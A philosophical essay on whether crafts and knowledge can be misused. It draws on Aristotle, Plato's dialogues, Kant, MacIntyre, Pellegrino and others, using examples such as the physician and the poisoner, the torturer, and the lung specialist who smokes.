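Aristotle opens the *Nicomachean Ethics* by saying that people think every art aims at some good. This is closer to the idea that crafts are directed toward the good, but it concerns what crafts are for, and the argument in *Metaphysics* Θ.2 does not rely on it. The end of a craft also may not be good all things considered. The end of generalship is victory, for example, and armies sometimes win wars they should not have started.

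### Is harming a patient an exercise of medicine?

Scholars disagree about what a two-way power does. The usual view is that its exercises are two contrary changes. Kim Frost describes medicine as a power to bring about health and disease in a patient. Stephen Makin says that a rational capacity to bring about a result is also the capacity to bring about its privation, and Jonathan Beere speaks of a single power to bring about either of two results. On this view, healing and harming are both exercises of medicine, just as heating is the exercise of heat.

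*Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* argues that the exercise of medicine is an act of knowing. A single body of knowledge lets the physician consider either what health is or what disease is. To change the patient's condition, she also needs other powers, especially desire.

The usual view has a good deal of support. Aristotle calls crafts sources of change in something else and compares them to heat, whose exercise is certainly a change. In Θ.5 he also seems to say that powers involving reason produce contraries. But some of this support depends on the translation. In one English version of Θ.2, the medical art "can produce" disease and health, while in a more literal translation it is only "of" health and disease. This could mean that medicine produces both or that it is knowledge of both.

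The main evidence for the newer view is Aristotle's explanation of why medicine concerns contraries, health and disease. He says that an account reveals both a thing and its privation, which is a point about knowledge. He applies the same principle to first philosophy, the study of being as such, which produces nothing. In Book Γ of the *Metaphysics*, he argues that first philosophy must study difference as well as sameness and inequality as well as equality.

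Aristotle also says in *On the Soul* that reason by itself does not start movement. Someone with medical knowledge is not always healing, because something other than knowledge is in control. The *Philosophy* article therefore finds two sources of change in every case of healing or harming. The physician works out what to do by starting from the account of health, and her desire moves her to act.

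The newer view seems to fit the explanation in Θ.2 better, but it makes medicine look much less like a power to change things, which Aristotle plainly says it is. Still, an account can be a source of change, though less directly than a fire is. As Grgić notes, a builder's desire for money may explain why he is moving his arms, but not why these movements amount to laying foundations. To explain that, we have to mention his knowledge of building.

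Either way, medical knowledge does not determine whether the patient lives. If Frost, Makin and Beere are right, the physician exercises medicine when she poisons him. On the newer view, she exercises it when she works out how his health could fail, and poisoning him also requires her desire for his death. The newer view makes it easier to explain why it is harmless to teach medical students which doses are fatal, because they can exercise medicine by learning this without harming anyone.

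### If craft is a settled disposition, how can it go both ways?

Aristotle's definition of craft creates a puzzle. In Book VI, chapter 4 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he calls craft a *hexis*, the same word he uses for justice. If medicine is a *hexis* in the way justice is, it should include a motivation to heal and should not also be a capacity to harm.

Part of the trouble may be that Aristotle's vocabulary does not always separate virtue from capacity. Grgić notes that the *Eudemian Ethics* describes virtue as a *dunamis*, the usual word for a power or capacity.

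A more interesting solution is that understanding is only part of a craft. A doctor's understanding can be used to heal or to harm, for the reasons given in Θ.2. But someone who learns medicine also spends years trying to make sick people better, under teachers who expect her to do so, and she usually comes to want it herself. Medicine in the fullest sense would include this motivation, so as a whole it would be a disposition to heal.

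This is plausible as a description of medical training, but it fits awkwardly with Aristotle's remark in the next chapter that, in a craft, someone who errs willingly is preferable to someone who errs unwillingly. If medicine includes a disposition to heal, then deliberately harming a patient is evidence that a physician lacks part of her craft, just as deliberately cheating a customer is evidence that a shopkeeper lacks justice. Aristotle could reply that his remark is only about the understanding a craft involves, but he would then be using "craft" more narrowly than he defined it a few lines earlier.

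The solution also makes the direction of the craft depend on how people learn it. A student could presumably study the same drugs and doses under a teacher who trains poisoners. She would acquire much of the same understanding but different habits.

### The physician and the poisoner

Immanuel Kant makes the point more bluntly in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). His "imperatives of skill" tell people how to reach an end they might have. They do not address whether the end is rational and good. His example is a physician's rules for making a patient thoroughly healthy and a poisoner's rules for making sure that he dies. Kant says the two sets of rules are "of equal value in this respect", because each achieves its purpose perfectly.

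Kant's words "in this respect" limit the comparison to how well the instructions achieve their purpose. He means that a bad purpose doesn't make instructions any worse as instructions, not that poisoning is as worthwhile as healing. A recipe for a deadly soup, for example, may be clear, accurate and impossible to get wrong.

Kant's comparison also differs from Aristotle's in having two sets of rules, neither more basic than the other. Aristotle has a single account, which is about health and covers disease only by negation. On Kant's view, then, the poisoner could know something the physician does not.

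Aristotle's argument covers only the contrary that an account of health reveals. Grgić makes this limit explicit by saying that a person can use one rational power for two results only if one result is the denial of the other. If a house, a stall and a garage have different accounts, a builder who can make all three has three powers. The same should be true of harm. A physician may know from her understanding of health that a patient will become ill without enough fluid, but she can't learn from it how to make a poison or hide it from a toxicologist.

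Aristotle's account doesn't fully explain even our knowledge of ordinary diseases. Malaria is a lack of health, but nobody could discover the parasite that causes it by thinking about what health is and then negating it. Someone who wanted to give people malaria would have to know about the parasite and the mosquitoes that carry it.

Physicians know a great deal about particular diseases and dangerous drugs because they need to diagnose illnesses and avoid overdoses. So in practice, learning to heal involves learning many ways to harm, but not all of them. A hospital doctor may be very good at treating mushroom poisoning without being able to recognise a death cap in the woods.

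## Does a craft aim by its nature at the good of what it serves?

A doctor who knows which doses are fatal can use that knowledge to hurt people, and on Aristotle's account, whether she does depends on her desires. In Book I of the *Republic*, Socrates takes the more hopeful view that every craft aims at the good of what it serves. If he is right, a physician who poisons a patient for money is not practising medicine.

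### The physician in the strict sense

In Plato's text, Thrasymachus himself introduces the idea that Socrates needs. He has said that justice is the advantage of the stronger, meaning whoever rules. Socrates objects that rulers sometimes mistakenly give orders that are bad for themselves, so obeying them would be just but not to the rulers' advantage. Thrasymachus replies that a ruler who makes a mistake is not, strictly speaking, a ruler at that moment. In the same way, he says, people speak loosely when they say a physician made an error, because a physician errs only when his knowledge fails, and then he is not a physician.

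Socrates takes over this strict way of speaking. He asks whether a physician in the strict sense is a healer of the sick or an earner of fees, and Thrasymachus says a healer. The rest of the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A craft exists to provide something that its object lacks. People invented medicine because bodies are defective and need help.
2. A craft in the strict sense has no defects, so it needs nothing for itself.
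3. So a craft seeks the advantage of its object and not its own. Medicine seeks the advantage of the body, and horsemanship that of horses.
4. A craft rules over its object and is stronger than it.
5. So every craft seeks the advantage of the weaker party, and a ruler in the strict sense seeks the advantage of the people he rules.

Paul Shorey, who translated Plato's *Republic*, calls the craftsman here an ideal and compares him with the "economic man" of modern debates. He thinks Socrates' reply is fair, because anyone who replaces the actual person with an abstraction has to do so consistently. Thrasymachus wanted rulers who never make mistakes, and such rulers turn out to have no selfish interests either.

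Step 1 suits medicine better than calculation, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, doesn't take care of anything. A more serious problem is that step 3 includes only two possible beneficiaries, the craft and its object. Even if a craft needs nothing for itself, it may serve somebody else, such as a customer or an owner.

### Thrasymachus' shepherd

Thrasymachus objects that shepherds fatten their sheep for the good of their masters and themselves. Socrates answers that Thrasymachus is no longer using "shepherd" in the strict sense. A man who thinks about eating his flock is acting as a banqueter, and one who thinks about its price is acting as a money-maker. As a shepherd, he is concerned only with what is best for the sheep.

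Socrates supports this with an argument about pay. Medicine gives people health, piloting gives them safety at sea, and wage-earning gives them wages. A pilot may become healthier from a voyage, but nobody would therefore call piloting a kind of medicine. Likewise, medicine does not become a kind of wage-earning when a physician earns a fee while treating a patient. Since all paid craftsmen receive money, Socrates infers that they get it from a separate wage-earning art that they share, which each practises alongside his own. A physician who works for nothing still benefits her patient.

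According to Socrates, this is also why rulers expect pay. Ruling benefits the ruled, so nobody takes it on without money, honour or a penalty for refusing. For good people, the worst penalty is being ruled by someone worse than themselves. In a city of good men, he says, people would compete to avoid office as eagerly as they now compete to get it.

The argument about pay seems partly right, because a patient whose doctor cares only about her fee may still get well, and we judge the treatment by whether he does. But wage-earning looks like an exception to Socrates' rule, since it benefits the person who practises it.

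The reply to Thrasymachus also works less well for other kinds of farming. A foie gras farmer force-feeds ducks or geese until their livers are several times the normal size. He has to know a good deal about birds, and a good result in his trade is plainly bad for them. Even if he is not really practising the art of looking after birds, as Socrates could say, he is practising a skill that does not aim at the good of the birds.

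### The best guardian and the best thief

A few pages earlier, Socrates seemed to hold almost the opposite view. He began with boxing, where the person best at landing a blow is also best at avoiding one, and led Polemarchus to agree that whoever is best at guarding a thing is also best at stealing it. He also cited Homer, who approves of Odysseus' relative Autolycus for outdoing everyone in theft and perjury.

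The two arguments reach different conclusions, but both could be true, because one is about what a knowledgeable person can do and the other is about what makes someone a physician or a shepherd. A night watchman's job is to keep burglars out, and he does it better if he knows how they get in. He could use the same knowledge to burgle the building, but then he would not be doing his job.

This makes Socrates consistent, though at some cost. The good direction now belongs to the job, while the knowledge can still go either way.

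Socrates briefly makes a stronger claim between these two arguments. He asks whether musicians can use the art of music to make people unmusical, or horsemen can use horsemanship to make people bad with horses, and Polemarchus says this is impossible. Socrates compares these arts to heat, which cannot chill things, and concludes that just people cannot use justice to make others unjust.

Aristotle later used heat to make the opposite point, that heat can only heat but a craft can produce either of two opposite results, and he seems to be right. A violin teacher who wants a pupil to fail can teach him a bow hold that will limit him for years. She knows which hold to teach because she knows how to play. We can deny that she makes him unmusical "by the art of music" only if that phrase already means using the art for its proper purpose.

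### Who is to blame when a pupil misuses a craft?

In Plato's *Gorgias* (Lamb's translation, from the Perseids project), the famous rhetoric teacher Gorgias puts responsibility for how a skill is used on the person who uses it. He begins by boasting that he has often persuaded his brother's patients to take medicine or submit to surgery when his brother, a doctor, could not. He says that an orator would also beat a doctor in a contest before an assembly for the post of public physician.

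He then warns that a man who has learned to box should not hit his father or his friends. But if he does, people should not hate or banish his trainer. The trainer taught him to fight so that he could defend himself against enemies and wrongdoers, and the pupil misused the skill. He concludes that neither the art nor the teacher is wicked, and that anyone who misuses rhetoric deserves the punishment himself.

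Much of this defence is sensible, but it seems too general. It would be unfair to punish a driving instructor because a former pupil used a car to escape from a bank robbery. But if the pupil had said at the first lesson that he wanted to learn to drive for the robbery, the instructor would share the blame. Gorgias also says only that trainers pass on their skill *with a view to* its rightful use. This describes what the trainers want, and a pupil can learn everything they teach him without wanting the same thing.

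Gorgias soon gets into difficulty because he also says he would teach a pupil about justice if the pupil didn't already know about it. Socrates thinks that anyone who has learned about justice is just, so a properly taught orator would never misuse rhetoric, and Gorgias would have no misuse to excuse. Later in the dialogue, Socrates applies similar reasoning to teachers who complain that their pupils have wronged them. Such teachers, he says in Perseids' text, are also accusing themselves, since they claimed to have done those pupils good. This is a fair reply to someone who offers to make people better, but a boxing trainer has usually promised only to improve their boxing.

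### Crafts and knacks

Socrates has another reason for denying that rhetoric is a craft people sometimes misuse. He thinks it is a knack for pleasing people rather than a craft. Gymnastics and medicine look after the body, and lawmaking and the administration of justice look after the soul. Each has an imitation that aims at pleasure and ignores what is best. Beautifying oneself imitates gymnastics, cookery imitates medicine, sophistry imitates lawmaking, and rhetoric imitates justice. Socrates says a doctor would starve if he had to compete with a cook before a jury of children over which of them understood food.

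The cook ignores what is best and cannot explain the nature of what he provides. Plato repeats the division later in the dialogue, where he distinguishes pursuits that involve knowing only how to bring about pleasure from those that involve knowing what is good and bad.

Socrates faults cookery because cooks can't explain why their methods work and because they aim at pleasure rather than at what is best for the people they serve. These two faults don't always occur together. A skilled poisoner can explain exactly how her drug works and why it needs six hours, yet she aims neither at what is best for her victim nor at pleasing him. Socrates' division between craft and flattery has no obvious place for her.

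The thief is a similar case. An expert burglar can open almost any lock, explain why a method works on one lock but not another, and teach an apprentice, so he seems to have a craft. But Tankha (1990) points out in *The Analogy Between Virtue and Crafts in Plato's Early Dialogues* that for Plato a craft must also make something that meets human needs. This requirement would probably exclude burglary, but only because of what the burglar's skill is for, since he might know locks as well as a locksmith does.

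Socrates sees a limit to the good that a craft can do. Later in the *Gorgias* (Perseids text), he describes a ship's pilot who brings a family and their belongings safely from Egypt for a couple of drachmas, then walks quietly beside his ship. The pilot doesn't boast, because he doesn't know which passengers he has helped by keeping them from drowning and which he has harmed. The voyage has not made them better in body or soul, and Socrates thinks that a man with an incurably wicked soul would be better off dead.

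The point about the pilot does not depend on that last claim. The benefit his craft offers is safety at sea, which, like the gang leader's recovery, may not be good all things considered.

### Practices and internal goods

The best-known modern version of Socrates' view concerns shared activities rather than single skills. In *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), an excerpt from *After Virtue*, MacIntyre defines a *practice* as a complex, cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. By trying to meet these standards, people achieve goods that belong to the activity, and over time they extend their abilities and their ideas of what is worth achieving. Football, chess, farming, architecture and medicine are practices, but throwing a ball well, planting turnips and laying bricks are not.

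MacIntyre explains these goods with the example of a child who likes sweets and has no interest in chess. An adult offers him fifty cents' worth of sweets for each weekly game, and the same again if he wins. As long as he wants only the sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. But he may come to value what chess itself offers, such as a particular kind of analysis and imagination, and if he cheats then, he defeats only himself.

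Sweets, money and fame are *external goods*, because people can get them in other ways. People can get *internal goods* only through chess or something very like it, and only those with experience of the activity can judge them. Socrates similarly separates healing from earning fees, but MacIntyre also explains how someone might start out working for the fee and come to care about the work.

According to MacIntyre, people cannot achieve internal goods without justice, courage and honesty. A beginner must accept that others know better, listen to criticism and admit mistakes. Members of a practice have to recognise good work whoever did it. A professor who marks a student down for having dandruff is not holding that student to the same standard as everyone else. Members sometimes have to take risks for the work, too. The virtues also protect a practice from the institutions that support it.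 Hospitals, for example, need money and status and may put them before medicine.

But MacIntyre allows that a skilled person, even a great violinist, may be vicious. He says that such people depend on the virtues of others to keep the practice going, and that they miss its internal goods. The second claim is convincing about a chess player who cheats, but less so about a violinist who practises honestly for eight hours a day and is cruel to his children. It isn't clear why his cruelty would stop him from achieving what is valuable in playing the violin.

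He also says that a practice is never just a set of technical skills. So even if practices need virtues, it does not follow that skills do. The virtues a practice needs are mostly ones its members show each other. A team of chemists could share credit fairly, report failed experiments honestly and face personal risks bravely while developing a nerve gas.

### The internal morality of medicine

The physician and bioethicist Edmund Pellegrino defended a view closer to Socrates' own, most fully in *The Internal Morality of Clinical Medicine* (2001). He argued that the moral rules of medicine come from what medicine is, not only from law or general ethics. In his account, medicine starts from illness, which leaves a person vulnerable and dependent on someone who knows more than he does. By offering to help, the doctor promises to be competent and to use her competence for the patient's good.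 Treatment then aims at a decision that is right for this patient, taking into account both his physical health and his own view of his good.

If Pellegrino is right, a surgeon who performs a profitable but useless operation breaks a rule of medicine, however neatly she sews up the wound. His account explains very well why patients feel betrayed by such a surgeon and not merely cheated, as they might by a dishonest car dealer. But it depends largely on the doctor's offer of help, and a person could know everything the surgeon knows without ever having made that offer.

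Christine Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution* (2009) offers a more general way to defend a built-in aim. She argues that some standards are *constitutive* of an activity, meaning that a person must be guided by them to be doing it at all. A house is a kind of shelter, so someone building a house is already trying to make something that keeps out the rain. On this view, building a house and building a good house are the same activity. Healing might likewise be constitutive of medicine.

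David Enoch raises a difficulty for arguments of this type in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Someone who ignores the rules of chess is not playing chess, but this gives her no reason to play chess instead of some other game with the same pieces. A poisoner can likewise agree that she isn't practising medicine but deny that this gives her a reason to practise it instead.

### The torturer and the doctor at an execution

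A skilled torturer knows where a body is most sensitive, how much it can bear and when to stop so that the victim doesn't die. He has complete power over his victim, as Socrates says a craft has power over its object, but he does not seek the victim's advantage. Socrates would presumably deny that torture is a craft, and Pellegrino would say that a doctor who advises the torturer violates the morality of medicine, but neither reply shows that the torturer knows less about pain than an average anaesthetist.

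MacIntyre discusses this case later in the same chapter of *After Virtue*. He doesn't believe torture is a practice in his sense, but he allows that there may be practices that are simply evil. He also says that good practices can have bad results, as when a painter is so absorbed in his work that he neglects his family.

MacIntyre's definition of a practice does not seem to exclude torture. A secret police force could have demanding standards, a long tradition and officers who trust each other completely. If "internal goods" are whatever the members of a practice learn to value, these officers may have some. If internal goods must really be good, torture is not a practice, but only because the definition already requires goodness. Thieves raise the same problem, since Socrates remarks later in *Republic* I that a band of robbers could achieve nothing if its members were unjust to each other.

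MacIntyre's main answer is that practices are only the first of three stages in his account of virtue. The other two are the good of a whole human life and the moral tradition a person belongs to. These let him condemn a practice that is well run and evil, but the standard he uses comes from outside the practice.

Executions are less straightforward, because the doctors involved disagree about what the good of the patient is. In a lethal injection, someone must find a vein, insert a line and give the right dose of each drug. The American Medical Association forbids physicians to take part, even by choosing the injection site or monitoring the prisoner's heart. But some do, and the surgeon Atul Gawande interviewed several of them for *When Law and Ethics Collide* (2006). One compared the prisoner to a patient dying of cancer, since the man was going to die anyway and a doctor could at least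 make sure he did not suffer.

The AMA's rule seems better to me, since a cancer doctor is not helping the cancer. But the two sides do not disagree about how to insert the intravenous line, so someone could know everything about veins and anaesthetics and still not know which side was right.

### Does the aim belong to the profession?

The natural reply to Socrates and Pellegrino is that aims like healing belong to a profession, not to the skills its members use. Dougherty draws a similar distinction between having a skill and filling a role. A surgeon struck off the register for taking bribes is no longer a member of the profession, but she can still remove an appendix.

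Professions can also change their aims without losing their skills. Doctors prescribe contraceptives and perform cosmetic surgery for healthy people. Robert Veatch argues in *The Impossibility of a Morality Internal to Medicine* (2001) that the ends of medicine have to come from outside it. Whether doctors should do these things depends on what people have reason to want from them, which medical skill does not settle.

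A defender of Socrates could say that this separates know-how from its purpose too sharply. Doctors learn anatomy to treat people, and that purpose affects what they notice. A good doctor who sees a man limping across a car park may start to wonder about his hip without deciding to. Her textbooks are also organized for diagnosing and treating disease rather than causing it.

This suggests that medical knowledge is better suited to healing than to harm, and a poisoner who used the textbooks would have to rearrange some of the material. But knowledge can suit a purpose without giving the person who has it a motive to pursue that purpose. A bread knife is better suited to cutting bread than to stabbing people, but an angry man could still stab someone with it.

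### Why do doctors swear an oath?

In the ancient oath associated with Hippocrates, a doctor swears to use treatment to help the sick, never to injure them, and not to give anyone a deadly drug, even if asked. This promise might seem unnecessary if medicine already bound physicians to heal. It has a point because the doctor will know which drugs are deadly and will often be alone with people who cannot protect themselves.

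The oath does not prove that medicine lacks a built-in aim, since people sometimes swear to do what they ought to do anyway. A witness swears to tell the truth, although lying would be wrong even if she hadn't sworn. But she is bound by honesty, not by her knowledge of what she saw, since she could use that knowledge to lie convincingly.

Pellegrino can explain the oath more easily than Socrates can. In his view, a patient can safely rely on a doctor's knowledge partly because she has promised to help, and the oath makes that promise public. This is a good reason to have an oath, but it also means that the patient relies on the doctor's promise as well as her skill.

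In the ancient oath, the doctor also promises to teach medicine only to his own sons, his teacher's sons and pupils who have taken the oath. Gorgias, by contrast, agrees that he can make an orator of anyone who wants to learn from him. The doctors' rule would at least give a teacher a reason to refuse a pupil who would not promise to avoid poisoning people. But a pupil who intended to poison people could swear falsely and learn the same medicine as everyone else.

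## Is there a kind of knowledge that cannot be misused?

Learning more medicine would not stop a pupil who swears the doctors' oath falsely and then poisons people. Socrates thinks such a person lacks knowledge of what is really good and bad. If he had it, he would realise that murdering a patient is bad for the murderer too, and he would not want to do it. On this view, people can misuse most of what they know, but not their knowledge of good and bad.

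### Why a fool is better off poor

Plato gives the fullest version of the argument in *Euthydemus*. Socrates and a boy named Cleinias agree that everyone wants to prosper, and they list the things people consider good: wealth, health, good looks, family and honours, then self-control, justice, courage and wisdom. Socrates adds good luck, then removes it because he thinks wisdom already provides it. For example, he says, a sick person would rather take his chances with a wise doctor than with an ignorant one. Socrates exaggerates what wisdom can do, since even the best pilot can lose a ship in a freak storm, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on this claim.

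Socrates argues that good things help only people who use them. A carpenter with tools and wood gets nothing from them if he never builds anything. He must also use them rightly, because using a thing badly does more harm than leaving it alone. Carpentry is the knowledge that makes him use wood rightly, and Socrates infers that knowledge also makes people use wealth, health and beauty rightly.

He then concludes that someone without sense is better off with fewer advantages. Such a person makes fewer mistakes by doing less, and does less if poor, weak, obscure, slow or cowardly. A gambler who inherits a house, for example, can gamble it away. Wealth and health therefore have no value in themselves. They are worse than their opposites when ignorance guides their use and better when wisdom does, so he holds that wisdom is the only good and ignorance the only evil.

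The claim about the fool is true of the gambler but doubtful as a general rule, because money also protects people from the consequences of their mistakes. A rich man who makes a foolish investment can still afford food.

A more serious difficulty is that "right use" seems to change its meaning. Carpentry enables someone to use wood well by the standard of carpentry, whether he is making a table or a gallows. Likewise, knowledge of finance would enable him to use wealth well by the standard of finance. To make the use of wealth good all things considered, wisdom has to be a different kind of knowledge.

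Socrates makes a similar argument in Plato's *Meno* (Lamb's 1924 translation). Virtue is good, so it must be beneficial, and qualities of the soul benefit people only when wisdom guides them. Courage without sense is mere boldness, and it gets people hurt. He concludes that virtue is wholly or partly wisdom.

In both dialogues Socrates lists justice among the good qualities but gives no example of justice doing harm. Returning the madman's weapon would do harm, but he doesn't think returning it is just. Perhaps justice without sense isn't justice, in which case justice already includes some of the wisdom that is supposed to guide it.

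Plato's *Charmides* (Lamb's 1927 translation) distinguishes the knowledge of good and evil from ordinary expertise. Socrates imagines a city where nobody can pass himself off as an expert. Every doctor can really heal and every pilot can really sail, so people are healthier, travel more safely and wear better shoes, but Socrates isn't convinced that this would make them happy. His companion Critias eventually says that the knowledge that makes people happy is the knowledge of good and evil. They agree that without it, medicine would still produce health and shoemaking would still produce shoes, but nobody would do these things well and beneficially.

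In *The Argument from Benefit*, Tsouna (2022) infers that without ethical knowledge even the greatest technical achievements would be useless. This seems too strong. A child who recovers from pneumonia usually benefits, even if her doctor has never thought about what makes a life go well. Socrates could make the weaker claim that the doctor can't reliably tell when health will benefit a patient. Tsouna also points out that Socrates offers Critias only two options, that all kinds of knowledge contribute equally to happiness or that one contributes most. He leaves out the possibility that they contribute in different ways.

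### What does the ruling knowledge produce?

In the *Euthydemus*, Socrates and Cleinias look for a kind of knowledge that includes both how to make something and how to use it. Being able to turn rocks into gold would not benefit someone who didn't know how to use gold, and even knowing how to make people immortal would be worthless without knowing how to use immortality. Most arts fail this requirement. Lyre-makers leave the playing to musicians, and generals who have captured a city hand it over to politicians, just as quail-hunters hand their birds to quail-keepers.

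If a person needed some further knowledge to use the knowledge of good and bad well, he might lack it and misuse the knowledge of good and bad out of ignorance. The requirement that no further knowledge be needed helps to rule out this kind of misuse.

The best candidate is the art of ruling, or "kingly art", which uses what all the other arts produce. But Socrates then asks what the kingly art itself produces, as medicine produces health and farming produces food. It must produce something good, and Socrates and Cleinias have agreed that only knowledge is good. Making the citizens rich, free and peaceful is not enough, so the ruler has to make them wise. He doesn't teach them carpentry or shoemaking, so the only knowledge left for him to teach is the kingly art. The ruler makes people good, they make others good, and so on, but Socrates cannot say what any of them are good at.

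One solution is to deny that only knowledge is good. The earlier argument showed at most that wealth and health are not good *by themselves*, and Socrates said that they are greater goods than their opposites when wisdom guides their use. The kingly art could then produce health and wealth that people use well, and these would be good. This seems to stop the regress, but a ruler would still need to know which uses are good.

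Another solution is to deny that every art needs a separate product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when Critias says calculation produces nothing like a house or a garment, Socrates answers only that it is about the odd and the even. The Stoics, who regarded virtue as a craft of living, later developed this idea. In Cicero's *On Ends*, their spokesman compares wisdom to dancing rather than to medicine or navigation, because the end of dancing is the dancing itself. But a dancer can at least describe the steps, and a wise person should be able to say something about what living wisely involves.

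Tsouna takes happiness to be the object of the knowledge of good and evil. This knowledge might benefit people just by being present in them, by making their use of the other arts profitable, or both. Tankha instead identifies virtue with self-knowledge, and he says this explains why nobody can misuse it. He must mean more than knowing one's own character, since a con man may know exactly how charming he is and how he gets his way.

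Plato was apparently not satisfied with any quick answer. In Book VI of the *Republic*, Socrates mocks people who say the good is knowledge but, when asked what it is knowledge of, can only answer "of the good". He then says he cannot explain what the good is, and compares it to the sun.

It is also unclear how much wisdom can achieve on its own, since a wise person without food has little to use wisely. Many readers think Socrates claims in the *Euthydemus* that wisdom is enough for happiness. Jones (2013), in *Wisdom and Happiness in Euthydemus 278–282*, denies that Socrates argues for this or even assumes it, and thinks the claim is hard to reconcile with the argument Socrates gives.

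### Why would anyone who knows the good do it?

Suppose someone has this knowledge. He might still ignore it, or use it to do harm. As Nawar observes, many people find it implausible that a cognitive state could be enough to make someone good and happy. Socrates' answer depends on what people want, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Everyone wants what is good for them.
2. When people choose, they choose what they think is best for them out of what they can do.
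3. Someone who knows good and bad is right about what is best for him.
4. So he chooses what really is best for him.
5. So anyone who chooses badly is mistaken about what is good.

The conclusion is usually stated as the doctrine that no one errs willingly, which would mean that the voluntary wrongdoer of the *Hippias Minor* does not exist. Hannan points out that the doctrine also appears in the *Laws*, one of Plato's last works, so it was not confined to his early thought.

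The argument also explains why this knowledge, unlike medicine, would not need a separate desire to direct it. If everyone already wants what is good for them, a person who learns what that is needs no further desire to act on it.

Step 2 is the controversial one. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates defends it against the common view that anger, pleasure, love or fear can drag knowledge about like a slave. Most people say they often know what is best and could do it, but do something else because pleasure overcomes them.

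Socrates asks why most people call pleasures such as overeating bad. He thinks they can only point to later pain, such as illness or poverty. They also call surgery and military service good, despite the pain, because of the pleasures and relief that follow. So by their own standard, "good" and "pleasant" mean the same thing, and he can replace one word with the other. The claim that a man overeats, knowing it is bad, because pleasure overcomes him then becomes the claim that he does something bad, knowing it is bad, because the *good* overcomes him. Socrates says a rude questioner would laugh at this. It can only mean that the man accepts a greater evil in exchange for a smaller good, and Socrates thinks nobody would knowingly agree to that.

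Socrates explains the mistake by comparing pleasure with sight. Things look larger when they are near, and so do pleasures. Suppose a fourth glass of wine would bring 3 units of pleasure tonight and 5 units of pain tomorrow, but tomorrow's pain looks like only 2 from a distance. The drinker thinks he will gain 1 unit, but he will lose 2. An art of measurement would correct this, and Socrates says it would save our lives if our welfare depended on such choices.

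Scholars disagree about how seriously to take the argument. Wilburn (2016), in *Plato's Protagoras the Hedonist*, calls Socrates' appeal to hedonism puzzling. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates argues that pleasure and the good are not the same. According to Hannan, Roslyn Weiss thinks Socrates uses paradoxes of this kind mainly as weapons against the sophists. Socrates does tell the public that the sophists claim to cure ignorance, and that people fare badly because they won't pay for lessons, which sounds like a joke. Hannan herself thinks Plato is seriously developing an idea of knowledge as something that measures and produces good action.

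Whether or not Socrates believes in hedonism, his substitution depends on there being only one kind of good. Someone who can have either fifty dollars or two hundred has no reason to feel drawn to the fifty. But a father who knows that his daughter's concert matters more than finishing a novel may still be tempted to skip it, because the novel offers something the concert can't. Martha Nussbaum discusses this feature of the argument in *The Fragility of Goodness* (1986) and suggests that measuring all goods on one scale would also change what people desire.

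### The lung specialist who smokes

A lung specialist who has treated hundreds of smokers can state the risks accurately, and she sincerely thinks that cigarettes are not worth it. After dinner she says so again and then lights a cigarette.

Socrates would probably say that the cigarette looks better to the specialist for the few minutes when it is within reach. This must be true of some people who give in to temptation. But his conclusion covers anyone with "knowledge or thought" of a better action, so he also has to deny that people ever act against a mere opinion about what is best. If the specialist says while smoking that she shouldn't be, Socrates must hold that she doesn't quite believe it.

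Aristotle complains in Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that Socrates' view plainly conflicts with what people observe, but his own explanation concedes a good deal to Socrates. He compares the weak-willed person to a drunk who recites verses of Empedocles without having their meaning fully in mind. The comparison fits someone in a rage quite well, but it is less convincing for the specialist, who might calmly answer a patient's question about lung cancer while smoking.

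Donald Davidson explains weakness of will in *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970) by distinguishing the judgement that an action is better *in the light of all one's reasons* from the unconditional judgement that it is better. The specialist judges that not smoking is better in the light of all her reasons, but she does not judge it better unconditionally. Davidson closely connects intentional action to the unconditional judgement, and he treats weakness of will as irrational. But it seems possible for her to judge unconditionally that not smoking is better, and smoke anyway.

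The comparison with sight may also be less helpful to Socrates than he thinks. Two lines of equal length can look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after someone has measured them. A person who knows the measurements can ignore how the lines look, but a craving can still move the specialist to smoke when she has weighed the harm correctly.

Plato seems to allow for this in Book IV of the *Republic*. A man named Leontius wants to look at some corpses and is disgusted with himself for wanting to. He struggles, then runs up to them and tells his eyes to take their fill of the lovely sight. Socrates uses the story to show that desire and anger can conflict, and he also argues that desire can oppose reason. Knowledge of the good would then need help from well-trained desires, which is closer to what Aristotle later requires for practical wisdom.

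A defender of Socrates could reply that the specialist lacks knowledge in Plato's demanding sense. Hannan argues that Socrates' commitment to these doctrines led him to see knowledge as an infallible and robust power, much stronger than what people ordinarily call knowledge. But then the specialist could know everything in the medical journals, agree that smoking is bad for her, and still lack this stronger knowledge. If acting well is part of the test for having it, it is unsurprising that everyone who has it acts well.

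Even if the specialist does know better, she is failing to act on her knowledge, not misusing it. An example of misuse would be someone who uses the knowledge of good and bad to do harm, as the poisoner uses his knowledge to kill.

### Knowing what is good for others and not caring

A man who envies his sister understands what makes her life go well. He knows she cares little about money or reputation and most about one close friendship, so he spreads a rumour that ends it. An equally spiteful brother with a poorer understanding of what is good for people might have attacked her reputation at work and hurt her much less.

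A brother who uses his knowledge of what is good for his sister to harm her could have used it to help her, just as a doctor can use knowledge of health to heal or to harm. People generally desire their own good, but that desire does not prevent this misuse, because the brother's knowledge is about his sister's good.

In Plato's *Gorgias* (Lamb's 1925 translation), Socrates tells Gorgias that whoever has learned about justice is just. If he is right, a person who understood justice would not behave as the brother does. Socrates compares justice to crafts, saying that someone who has learned building is a builder and someone who has learned music is a musician. He adds that a just man never wants to act unjustly. But a person who has learned building may never want to build anything again, so the comparison shows at most that someone who has learned justice is *able* to act justly. The brother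 may have that ability too, and might even be good at teaching ethics.

Suppose he agrees that what he did was wrong but says he doesn't care. Philosophers call someone who makes moral judgements without being moved by them an *amoralist*, and they disagree about whether such a person could exist. *Internalists* think a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation with it, at least in a rational person. *Externalists* think the motivation comes from something else, such as sympathy or a desire to do what is right.

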